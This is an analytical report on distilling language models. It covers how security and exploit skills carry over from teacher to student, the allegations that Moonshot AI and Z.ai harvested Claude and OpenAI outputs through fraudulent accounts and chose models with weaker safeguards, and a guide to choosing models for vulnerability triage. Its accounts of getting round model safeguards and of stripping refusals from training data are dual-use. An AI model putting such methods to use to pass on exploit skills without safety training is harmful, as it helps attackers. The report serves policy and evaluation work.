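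Reinforcement learning can damage earlier skills too, especially when a developer trains for several goals in turn. *GLM-5* describes a final stage to repair this damage, which distills from versions of the model saved after earlier stages. The current model writes answers, the saved versions assign a probability to every token, and training moves the model back towards their probabilities.

GLM-5.3 shows little sign of such damage. It scores higher than GLM-5.2 on every test in the table of gains, though Z.ai chose which results to publish. But it did slightly worse than GLM-5.2 on Semgrep's search for website flaws, perhaps by chance.

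## Which skills distillation carries over

Reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from when it almost never succeeds at a task. Distillation avoids this problem because the student learns from successful work by a stronger model, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses that term for copying another company's model through distillation, often in breach of its terms of use. The training can be the same either way, but outsiders usually have much less access to the teacher.

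### The objective

The developer chooses a set of prompts, the teacher answers them, and training makes those answers more probable for the student:

distillation loss = −average of ln p_student(y | x)

Here x is one of the developer's prompts, y is the teacher's answer to it, and p_student(y | x) is the probability that the student gives that answer. This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answers as the examples. The loss is lowest when the student answers every prompt the way the teacher would.

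As in any supervised training, skills that the examples don't cover have no effect on the loss. If no prompt asks for a browser exploit, the student may still get better at writing exploits by learning related skills, such as using a debugger or testing a guess, but the loss doesn't measure that improvement.

When the teacher refuses a prompt, keeping the refusal in the training data teaches the student to refuse similar requests, while removing it leaves the student with no example for that prompt. The teacher's safeguards can also change which model the student learns from. Fable 5 routes some security requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a student meant to learn from Fable 5 would learn from Opus 4.8 on those requests.

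A small student may also be unable to reproduce all its training examples. Training reduces the average error across them, and rare kinds of example contribute little to that average, so the student is likely to learn them worst.

### A rare skill in a large dataset

Suppose a developer collects a million answers, 0.5% of the prompts concern exploit development, and the teacher refuses 95% of those. The number of useful exploit examples is:

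1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 250

If the developer keeps the refusals, the student sees 19 of them for every useful answer and will probably learn to refuse. If the developer removes them, the 250 useful answers make up 0.025% of the data. Making each of those answers 2.7 times as probable would lower the overall loss by 0.00025, so the developer could not tell from the loss whether the student had learned anything from them.

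These percentages are assumptions, and refusal rates vary widely between models and requests. Even 250 examples may be enough, since Amazon's CTF-Dojo project got a clear gain from 486 solved exercises. But those were its whole dataset, whereas the 250 examples above would be mixed with almost a million others. The answers that got past the teacher's safeguards also might not be typical of exploit development.

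### Full probabilities and on-policy distillation

A written answer shows only the tokens the teacher happened to choose. If the teacher gave one possible next token a probability of 60%, another 30% and a third 10%, the student sees just one of the three. A developer with access to the teacher's full probabilities can use a more informative loss at each point in the answer:

−Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

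The distillation loss sums over every possible token, so a single example also teaches the student about the alternatives to the token in the text. Companies can train this way with their own models, but *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders usually can't, because commercial services generally hide the teacher's token probabilities.

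Neither loss gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) tested a partial remedy, in which the student starts a solution and the teacher takes over at a random point. Adding even a small number of these examples produced measurable gains.

On-policy distillation goes further. The student writes all the answers itself, and the teacher scores them:

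on-policy loss = average of ln(p_student(y | x) / p_teacher(y | x)), over the student's own answers

The loss is high when the student generates text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The final repair stage of GLM-5's training used a version of this distillation method.

On-policy distillation helps the student correct its own mistakes, but it is not very good at introducing new techniques. Suppose a technique appears in 10% of the teacher's answers and 0.1% of the student's. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on the teacher's answers, so one example in ten demonstrates the technique. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own answers, so only one in a thousand gives the teacher a chance to reinforce it. A technique that never appears in the student's answers can't be reinforced at all, which could be a serious limitation for exploit development.

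*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on mathematics. The model solved 11.1% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt after training on traces it had written itself, compared with 8.7% after training on a teacher's traces. But with 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 46.7% of problems at least once after training on the teacher's traces and 41.7% after training on its own. The second difference is only one or two of the 30 problems, so it could be chance. A method that blended the two sources did best on both measures.

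The teacher's scores can also be a poor guide when the student produces text the teacher would never have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that just mixing teacher-written and student-written text can't remove both this problem and the accumulation of mistakes at the same time. A mixture can still work better than either source alone.

### Imitations of ChatGPT

In 2023, many developers hoped open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on two datasets. The broad one contained nearly 90,000 public conversations and answers on many subjects. The narrow one contained about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, written to resemble the Natural Questions test. The table shows the models' scores on that test, where ChatGPT scored 31.

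| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow dataset closed more than half of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. The broad dataset had many times more examples but made both models worse. Gudibande and colleagues think its conversational style conflicted with what the tests required. The test accepts only answers that exactly match the expected wording, so some of these gains and losses may reflect the form of the answers rather than the models' knowledge.

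Gudibande and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers across a broad range of tasks did not improve its scores on tests of general knowledge or programming. Starting with a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has from pretraining.

That conclusion fits factual knowledge better than reasoning. A student model learns one fact from the answer to a factual question, but it can use the method in a worked solution on other problems. The ChatGPT data contained few worked solutions as long as those that reasoning models now write.

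### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and six smaller models distilled from it in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the smaller models learned from 800,000 of R1's answers by supervised fine-tuning alone. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the table, answers without a long reasoning trace. The scores are percentages.

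| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
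| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student trails its teacher, R1, by about 2.3 in log-odds on both AIME, a mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so these scores don't suggest that mathematics is easier to pass on than programming. The student solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scores only half as high on LiveCodeBench. It beats GPT-4o at mathematics because R1's own lead over GPT-4o is largest there.

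Student size made a big difference on every benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter student is only about 0.4 behind R1 in log-odds on each of AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A large enough student can therefore be about equally close to its teacher in several subjects, at least when the teacher's answers cover them well. DeepSeek did not report security tests for these models.

The starting model also mattered a little. A distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 3.7 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on MATH-500 but 2 points higher on LiveCodeBench. This may be because the Qwen student started from a version specialised in mathematics.

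Distillation improved a model of this size much more than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and it still scored lower than the distilled version on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation improves small models with less computing power, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

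The number of examples probably matters too. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tuned a model on R1's reasoning from s1K-1.1, a set of about 1,000 problems. The model solved at most 10% of AIME 2024, far less than DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. But the starting models differed, which may also explain part of the gap.

### Data, traces and student size

DeepSeek's data covered several subjects. Distillation in one subject can be much less useful in others. For example, the student that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics solutions became worse at programming.

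Other studies suggest that poor transfer isn't inevitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found poor transfer from mathematics after brief training, but the result changed with longer training. Some experiments may therefore have stopped too soon. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) studied models that work with images as well as text, and found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning was clearly better at improving skills outside the training subject. Supervised fine-tuning did more for weaker models.

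Gains from on-policy distillation can also transfer to other subjects. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a student trained only on mathematics improved on science tests and scored higher than its teacher on a set of physics problems. The student evidently kept some of its own strengths while learning from the teacher, so a teacher's score isn't a strict upper limit on its student's.

The same study shows how the choice of data can favour one skill over another. Training only on mathematical proofs raised the student's score on a proof-writing test from 21.7 to 44.5. Adding problems whose answers a program can check lowered the final score to 38.5, erasing about a quarter of the gain, and did little for general mathematics. The mix mattered even though proof-writing and calculating answers are much closer to each other than exploit development is to most programming.

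The quality of distillation data depends on how the traces reason as well as on whether their answers are correct. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* cites a study in which traces that converged on a solution transferred better than traces that kept branching into new approaches, which taught student models to explore inefficiently even when the final answer was right. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) found that traces with wrong answers can improve reasoning outside the training subject, perhaps because many of their steps are still sound. Keeping only the traces that end in a successful exploit might therefore discard useful training data.

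Distillation during pretraining can also produce gains on unfamiliar text that a test on text like the training data would miss. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student with a small teacher became 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better at predicting unfamiliar, high-quality text.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether training on reasoning traces teaches new abilities or mainly the outward form of reasoning. Studies also disagree about whether fine-tuning on traces helps or hinders later reinforcement learning. The survey describes one case in which newer methods seemed to beat the usual order of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but the usual order did best once researchers found and fixed bugs in the training software.

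### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning and hides the full trace. Its paper *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues that hiding the trace helps prevent other developers from copying security skills. To test this, OpenAI had a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the full traces and the other on the summaries, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning.

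OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. The percentages below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). They are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
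| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The full traces helped on both tests, even though the teacher's work was defensive and ExploitBench measures attacks. OpenAI concludes that full traces can pass on skills useful beyond the original tasks. Some overlap is unsurprising, because defenders also trigger flaws to confirm them. But triggering every flaw would score only 31% on ExploitBench, so the student that scored 36.0% must have gone further on at least some flaws.

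Both students still fall far short of GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Because both were trained the same way, it's unclear from their results how much of that gap a larger dataset or more reinforcement learning would close.

Even the small amount of reinforcement learning made more difference than the choice between traces and summaries. The student trained on summaries scored higher on both tests after reinforcement learning than the student trained on traces did before it. Reinforcement learning also reduced the gap between the students on SEC-bench Pro from 2.3 to 0.3 in log-odds, but the gap on ExploitBench stayed at about 0.5. The score of 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro may partly reflect trouble with the test's tools or format, which a model can learn to fix quickly.

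The order reversed when the students had a smaller reasoning budget. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. The larger budget was about five doublings of the smaller one. Each doubling added an average of 4.5 percentage points for the student trained on full traces and 1.6 for the student trained on summaries.

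The student therefore seems to have learned from the full traces how to use long reasoning. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found something similar with science questions. Students trained only on a teacher's final answers were fast, but couldn't make use of extra reasoning time even when told to. Students trained on the full reasoning couldn't keep their answers short when asked. Students trained on a random mix of the two could do either.

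A full trace is also much longer than its summary, so part of the benefit may come from giving the student more text to learn from for every task. OpenAI is still testing other students and training methods. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it wants to keep its traces hidden and, according to 日本時事新聞, accuses people linked to Moonshot AI of trying to collect them.

### Style, format and refusals

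Writing style is one of the easiest things for a model to learn from a teacher, but most security benchmarks don't measure it. Gudibande and colleagues compared the style of LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's before and after training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA | After imitation | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

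People rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, although its factual accuracy had not improved. Raters without specialist knowledge easily missed the errors in fluent, well-organised answers. Similarly, a student model that has learned a strong model's style may write a convincing, detailed vulnerability report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and the maintainer then has to spend time disproving it.

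As with Amazon's solved exercises, part of a student model's benchmark gain may come from learning the format for issuing commands in the teacher's harness, and that part may disappear in a different harness.

Whether refusals carry over depends on the data. The imitation models in the 2023 study learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT does. Their training data included ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT declined requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can also acquire advanced coding skills through distillation with little or none of the teacher's safety training. This could happen with a dataset of successfully completed programming tasks, which contains few or no refusals.

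A model can pick up another model's habits by accident. DeepSeek says that some of the web pages in the pretraining data for R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not add them deliberately. A similar style is therefore weak evidence that one developer deliberately distilled another's model.

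## Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores?

In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3's release, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain the model's uneven results. Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so those answers would include few examples of exploit development. Kimi K3 could match Claude on standard benchmarks while falling far behind on exploits.

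The Decoder sees support for this in the joint British and American assessment, which tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. The results show that these models have exploit skills ordinary customers can hardly reach. But the American models would have scored the same whether or not Moonshot AI had trained on their answers.

There is fairly good public evidence that Moonshot AI collected Claude's answers. The evidence that Claude's refusals caused the exploit gap is much weaker.

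### The accusations and the replies

Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI on July 22 of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Kratsios wrote that the company had built an internal platform to do this, and that the platform could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He did not explain how the government knew. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot could have made those innovations and also distilled Fable.

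Anthropic's claims are far more specific than Kratsios's, although Anthropic is a competitor and outsiders can't check its logs. In February 2026, it attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot AI because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 23 million further exchanges between May and July to the company. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. It also alleges that the company obtained some of Claude's reasoning traces.

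OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attempt to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models that began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI but is unsure whether all of the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

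On September 8, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege Moonshot AI has taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

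Moonshot AI did not answer CyberScoop before it published its July article, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the agencies' advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the accusations about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

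### What Moonshot AI could have used in time

Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. That left Moonshot at most about six weeks to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result.

Six weeks is long enough to collect a lot of data. Anthropic earlier accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in the same length of time, according to CyberScoop. If Moonshot AI's 23 million exchanges were spread evenly over May, June and July, about 10 million took place between the two releases. An agent may need a hundred exchanges for one long task, so 10 million exchanges could represent as few as 100,000 tasks. That is still a large dataset compared with the 486 solved exercises that Amazon's CTF-Dojo project used to improve a model.

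Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI almost certainly began pretraining it long before Fable came out, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the later part of post-training. Older Claude models could have contributed much more, since Moonshot AI had allegedly been collecting their answers for about a year.

The campaign that OpenAI reported can explain very little about Kimi K3's scores. Its busiest days came more than a week after the model's release and after UK AISI / CAISI published the ExploitBench result on July 23, so most of what it collected could only have helped later models.

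### Fable or Opus as the teacher

Kratsios named Fable as the teacher, but Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models. The vast majority of the requests that Moonshot AI relayed in those ten days went to Opus, and Z.ai is the only company that Anthropic describes as trying to distill Fable.

The choice of teacher matters because Opus 4.8 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at developing exploits. The table shows the difference in log-odds between Kimi K3 and each possible teacher, using scores from Z.ai's August comparison. Negative values mean Kimi K3 scored lower.

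| Test | Kimi K3 against Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| DeepSWE | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| CyberGym | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| ExploitBench | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | −1.8 | −0.9 |

If Opus 4.8 was the main teacher, its refusals can explain only a small part of Kimi K3's gap to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 scores 40 on ExploitBench, only 8 points above Kimi K3. A student that copied Opus 4.8 perfectly, but without refusals, would still be 38 points behind Mythos 5. A student can outperform its teacher, so 40 isn't a strict limit. Earlier Opus models would probably have been even less useful as teachers, since Opus 4.6 hardly ever turned Firefox flaws into working exploits.

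But Kimi K3 is better than Opus 4.8 at programming, so copying Opus 4.8 can't account for all its general skill. Reinforcement learning, another teacher model or some late training on Fable's answers could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, it did not improve exploit development as much.

### Requests refused and requests never made

If Claude's refusals were the main obstacle, Kimi K3 should also be weak at other security tasks that Claude refuses. In the CyberDualEval study, Opus 4.8 refused 93% of requests for the less dangerous proofs of concept. Yet on CyberGym, where the task is to write a proof of concept, Kimi K3 scores slightly above Opus 4.8 and close behind Mythos 5. It also completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. It must have learned these skills from something other than Claude's answers to such requests.

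It is plausible that crashing a program is close to ordinary debugging, whereas a browser exploit needs techniques that rarely come up in programming work. If so, the distillation explanation depends on how specialised exploit development is as well as on what Claude refuses.

UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits. A student model trained on many of Claude's refusals would probably have learned to refuse too. So if Moonshot AI used Claude's answers, it probably either removed the refusals or sent few requests that Claude would refuse.

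Moonshot AI may well have sent Claude few requests for exploits. In February, Anthropic listed the skills Moonshot had targeted as reasoning and tool use by agents, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, and computer vision, but not security. The customers whose requests were relayed probably didn't ask for browser exploits very often. If Moonshot did send few such requests, Kimi K3 would have seen few of Claude's exploits even if Claude had no safeguards.

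Z.ai did ask for security help, and its experience is the best direct evidence for The Decoder's idea. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distill Fable's security skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up after the safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards can therefore keep exploit examples out of a dataset, but a determined developer may get them from another model.

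Anthropic's own research counts against the idea, because it found that distilling a leading model can help a student gain dangerous security abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about security. Anthropic published no scores with this finding, so the effect could be too small to matter here. OpenAI's experiment gives some idea of the size, since its better student reached 36% on ExploitBench after learning from programming and defensive work. Kimi K3's 32% is in the same range, although the two students started from different models and were trained differently.

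### Rival explanations

Kimi K3 may have scored low on ExploitBench simply because it was several months behind the best closed models. AISI measured lags of four to seven months for earlier open-weight models. A similar lag would put Kimi K3, released in July, level with the best closed models of December to March, before April's large jump in security ability.

But a model that is equally far behind in everything should also trail in programming, and Kimi K3 doesn't on DeepSWE. A uniform lag can explain its weak exploit scores only if DeepSWE greatly exaggerates its programming ability. Saying that the lag is longer for exploits than for programming restates the gap without explaining it.

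Moonshot AI may instead have trained Kimi K3 on many programming tasks and few security tasks. The model should then be strong on DeepSWE, fairly good at security work that resembles debugging, and weak where an attack needs specialised techniques, which closely matches its scores. This explanation also accounts for the CyberGym score better than Claude's refusals do, and it doesn't depend on whether Moonshot AI used distillation. But an explanation like this is easy to fit to scores that are already known, and confirming it would require a list of the training tasks.

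Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a similar profile, with a good CyberGym score but very few successes on ExploitGym. If training on Claude's answers produces this profile, one would expect to see it in Qwen, because Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, the largest campaign it has measured. Anthropic says the exchanges targeted software engineering and other long tasks. It links them to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 and doesn't mention 3.8, though 3.8 could have inherited the gains from those earlier models.

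Alibaba allegedly collected more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot AI did, yet Qwen3.8-Max produced fewer than half as many exploits as Kimi K3. That result makes equal sense if Claude's answers pass on little exploit skill or if neither company did much security training, so the comparison doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

A more useful comparison would be a model that is also relatively better at programming than at exploits, but whose developer did not have to get past another company's safeguards. Anthropic's Opus 5 comes closest. It leads Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE but trails Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym, so a model can have this pattern for reasons other than another company's safeguards. However, Opus 5 trails Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym by only 0.4 in log-odds, while Kimi K3 trails Mythos 5 by 1.8.

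GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence that security training matters, because post-training alone took Z.ai's model from behind Kimi K3 on ExploitBench to well ahead of it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only a month after Kimi K3, so a general lag of a few months is not enough to explain Kimi K3's result.

According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers made security puzzles from public vulnerability records and collected the other American model's solutions. If so, GLM-5.3 had a teacher, and its gains can't be counted as further evidence against distillation. It isn't known how much those solutions contributed to the gains, compared with reinforcement learning. Either way, Z.ai deliberately sought security practice for its model, and Moonshot AI hasn't been accused of doing the same.

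Kimi K3 therefore most likely scores poorly on exploit tasks because it had too little security training. Claude's refusals may have contributed to the shortage, but Moonshot AI could have trained the model on exploit tasks without Claude, because a program can score the attempts.

### Evidence that could decide the question

Kimi K3's post-training data would be the most direct evidence. If Moonshot AI often asked Claude for exploits and had to discard the refusals, The Decoder's explanation is largely right. If it rarely asked, the safeguards made little difference. If the data contain thousands of successful exploits, a lack of examples can't explain the weak scores, and the cause may be the base model or the training method.

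Anthropic could answer part of this without Moonshot AI's help by publishing the share of the 23 million exchanges that concerned exploit development and the share of those requests that its safeguards blocked. Readers could then tell whether Claude refused such requests or Moonshot AI never made them, at least for the accounts Anthropic identified.

A controlled experiment could show how much the missing examples matter. Researchers would train two students from the same starting model on equal amounts of a strong teacher's output. One student would train only on general programming and agent tasks, while the other would train on the same mix with a small share replaced by security tasks. If the students tied on DeepSWE but the one with security examples did far better on ExploitBench, missing examples could produce a profile like Kimi K3's. If both did well on ExploitBench, general distillation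 would pass on too much exploit skill for The Decoder's explanation to work. OpenAI's experiment doesn't test this because both of its students learned from the same tasks. Training another copy of the starting model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks alone, without a teacher, would show whether distillation is needed to produce the profile.

Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, a testing institute could also give it security training in an isolated environment and test it on flaws disclosed after its release. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would be expensive. If modest training brought it up to GLM-5.3's level, Kimi K3 probably already had most of the underlying skills and lacked practice in using them for exploits. If it barely improved, the weakness might come from pretraining, or the training might have been too brief. Even a large improvement would not show whether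 Kimi K3 lacked practice because Claude refused to help or because Moonshot AI never asked it to.

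## Choosing a model for a specific security task

Suppose a software company gets hundreds of vulnerability reports a year about its code from outside researchers, automatic scanners and other people's AI agents, and most describe no real flaw. The security team wants a model to check each report against the code and decide whether an engineer needs to look at it and how urgently. A general ranking can help the team draw up a shortlist, but not pick the best model on it.

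### What a general ranking can predict

Predictive validity, or criterion validity, is how well a test predicts results outside the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, describes the link between benchmark scores and practical usefulness as relatively unexplored. Evidence is better on how well public benchmarks predict one another.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores, predicted them from the rest, and checked whether the predictions put pairs of models in the right order on each benchmark. The order was right for 92.1% of pairs at least 5 points apart and for 83.8% of all pairs. These are medians across benchmarks, so they can't be combined exactly, but they imply that the predictions were right for only about 56% of pairs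 less than 5 points apart, which is little better than chance.

A general ranking therefore helps rule out clearly weaker models but is poor at ordering the leaders. Even the 92.1% may be optimistic for the company's purposes, because it comes from predicting public scores rather than performance on private code.

Rankings made only from security tests have the same weakness. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight security tests. A single factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, so the tests mostly agreed on which models were strong and which were weak. Yet two tests of the same task, scoring how severe a vulnerability is, ranked the models quite differently, with a rank agreement of 0.29 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The tests differed in how they extracted and scored the answers. When the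 researchers ran all eight tests with standard settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one test.

### Finding the nearest public test

The team should first identify the stage of security work it needs help with. Triage, for example, consists of rejecting false alarms and judging severity. It doesn't require writing a browser exploit, so the team has little reason to pay for the model that leads ExploitBench if it only needs help with triage.

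*SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a public test that closely matches the task of rejecting false alarms. It combines 299 real flaws with 2,438 alerts from a scanner that searches code for suspicious patterns. Feiglin and Dar presume that those alerts are false, though a few may be real. The model can explore the code before it gives a verdict. The last two rows below are calculated for comparison.

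| Source of verdicts | Verdicts that are right | Real flaws caught | "Real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt by a security expert | 64% | 58% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 57% | 57% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt by a security expert | 48% | 72% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, simple prompt | 68% | 24% | 10% |
| Calling everything real | 11% | 100% | 11% |
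| Calling everything a false alarm | 89% | 0% | – |

The first column is nearly useless for choosing a model. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest score of the four set-ups mainly because it labels most things false alarms, and a program that labeled everything a false alarm would score 89%. In the other two columns, the Gemini and Claude set-ups did only slightly better than guessing, and Llama 4 Maverick did no better than guessing.

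*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) is the nearest test of how well models judge severity. It used 240 real reports from a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws. The models had to rate each flaw on the standard severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The best model put 49.6% of reports in the right band, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Most errors were overestimates. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues found that models often treated harm described as possible as if the researcher had demonstrated it.

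Both studies used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, so the team can't use the results to rank current models. It can run its own candidates on the same public cases, and it now knows to check for inflated severity ratings.

Before relying on any public test, the team should check that the models on its shortlist don't all score near the maximum. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) reports near-perfect scores on general security quizzes, but no model got more than 62.4% on questions about configuring one manufacturer's security products. On questions about an industrial security standard, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 81%. A newer model with a better general score can still do worse on questions about the system a team looks after.

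Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Irregular still recommends saturated tests for confirming that a model meets a minimum standard, comparing smaller models, and noticing when an update has made a model worse.

### Building a private set of cases

The team's own closed reports are the best guide to its future ones, because public tests may use different programming languages or kinds of software. For example, *BenchBrowser* (2026) notes that tests for writing functions are mostly in Python and rank models differently from one subset to the next.

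Suppose the company has 500 closed reports that it never published, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. It uses 100 to adjust its prompts and keeps the other 400 for the final comparison. Of those 400, 100 describe real flaws and 300 are harmless. The company keeps the two sets separate because a team that tunes its set-up on the final cases will overestimate how well it works.

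The test set needs harmless cases, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would get full marks if the set contained only real flaws. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found false positive rates of 15% to 46% when leading models judged single functions. The harmless cases should be ones that once looked convincing, since obviously bad reports are easy to reject.

Two engineers should label each case independently. Feng and colleagues looked closely at four reports and found that the two published severity ratings disagreed on three. If the company's own engineers disagree that often, a model's apparent errors on severity may just be differences in judgment.

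### Running the candidates as they will be used

The team should test each candidate in the harness it plans to use, with the same prompt, tools and time limit. If it plans to buy an ordinary commercial subscription, it should test that version with the safeguards on, since refusals can change which model ranks higher. Some companies won't send reports about unpatched flaws to an outside service because the reports are sensitive. They should test only models they can host themselves, at the numerical precision they can afford to run.

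Clear instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes agents that searched for flaws and filed reports on them. Without written rules for reports, a maintainer could have accepted 17% to 51% of the findings as filed. With rules that required stored evidence, one cause per report and no exaggerated severity, the share was 74% to 81%. The rules helped both an open and a closed model. The team should therefore write its rules before comparing models, or it may pay for a stronger model when a paragraph of instructions would have been enough.

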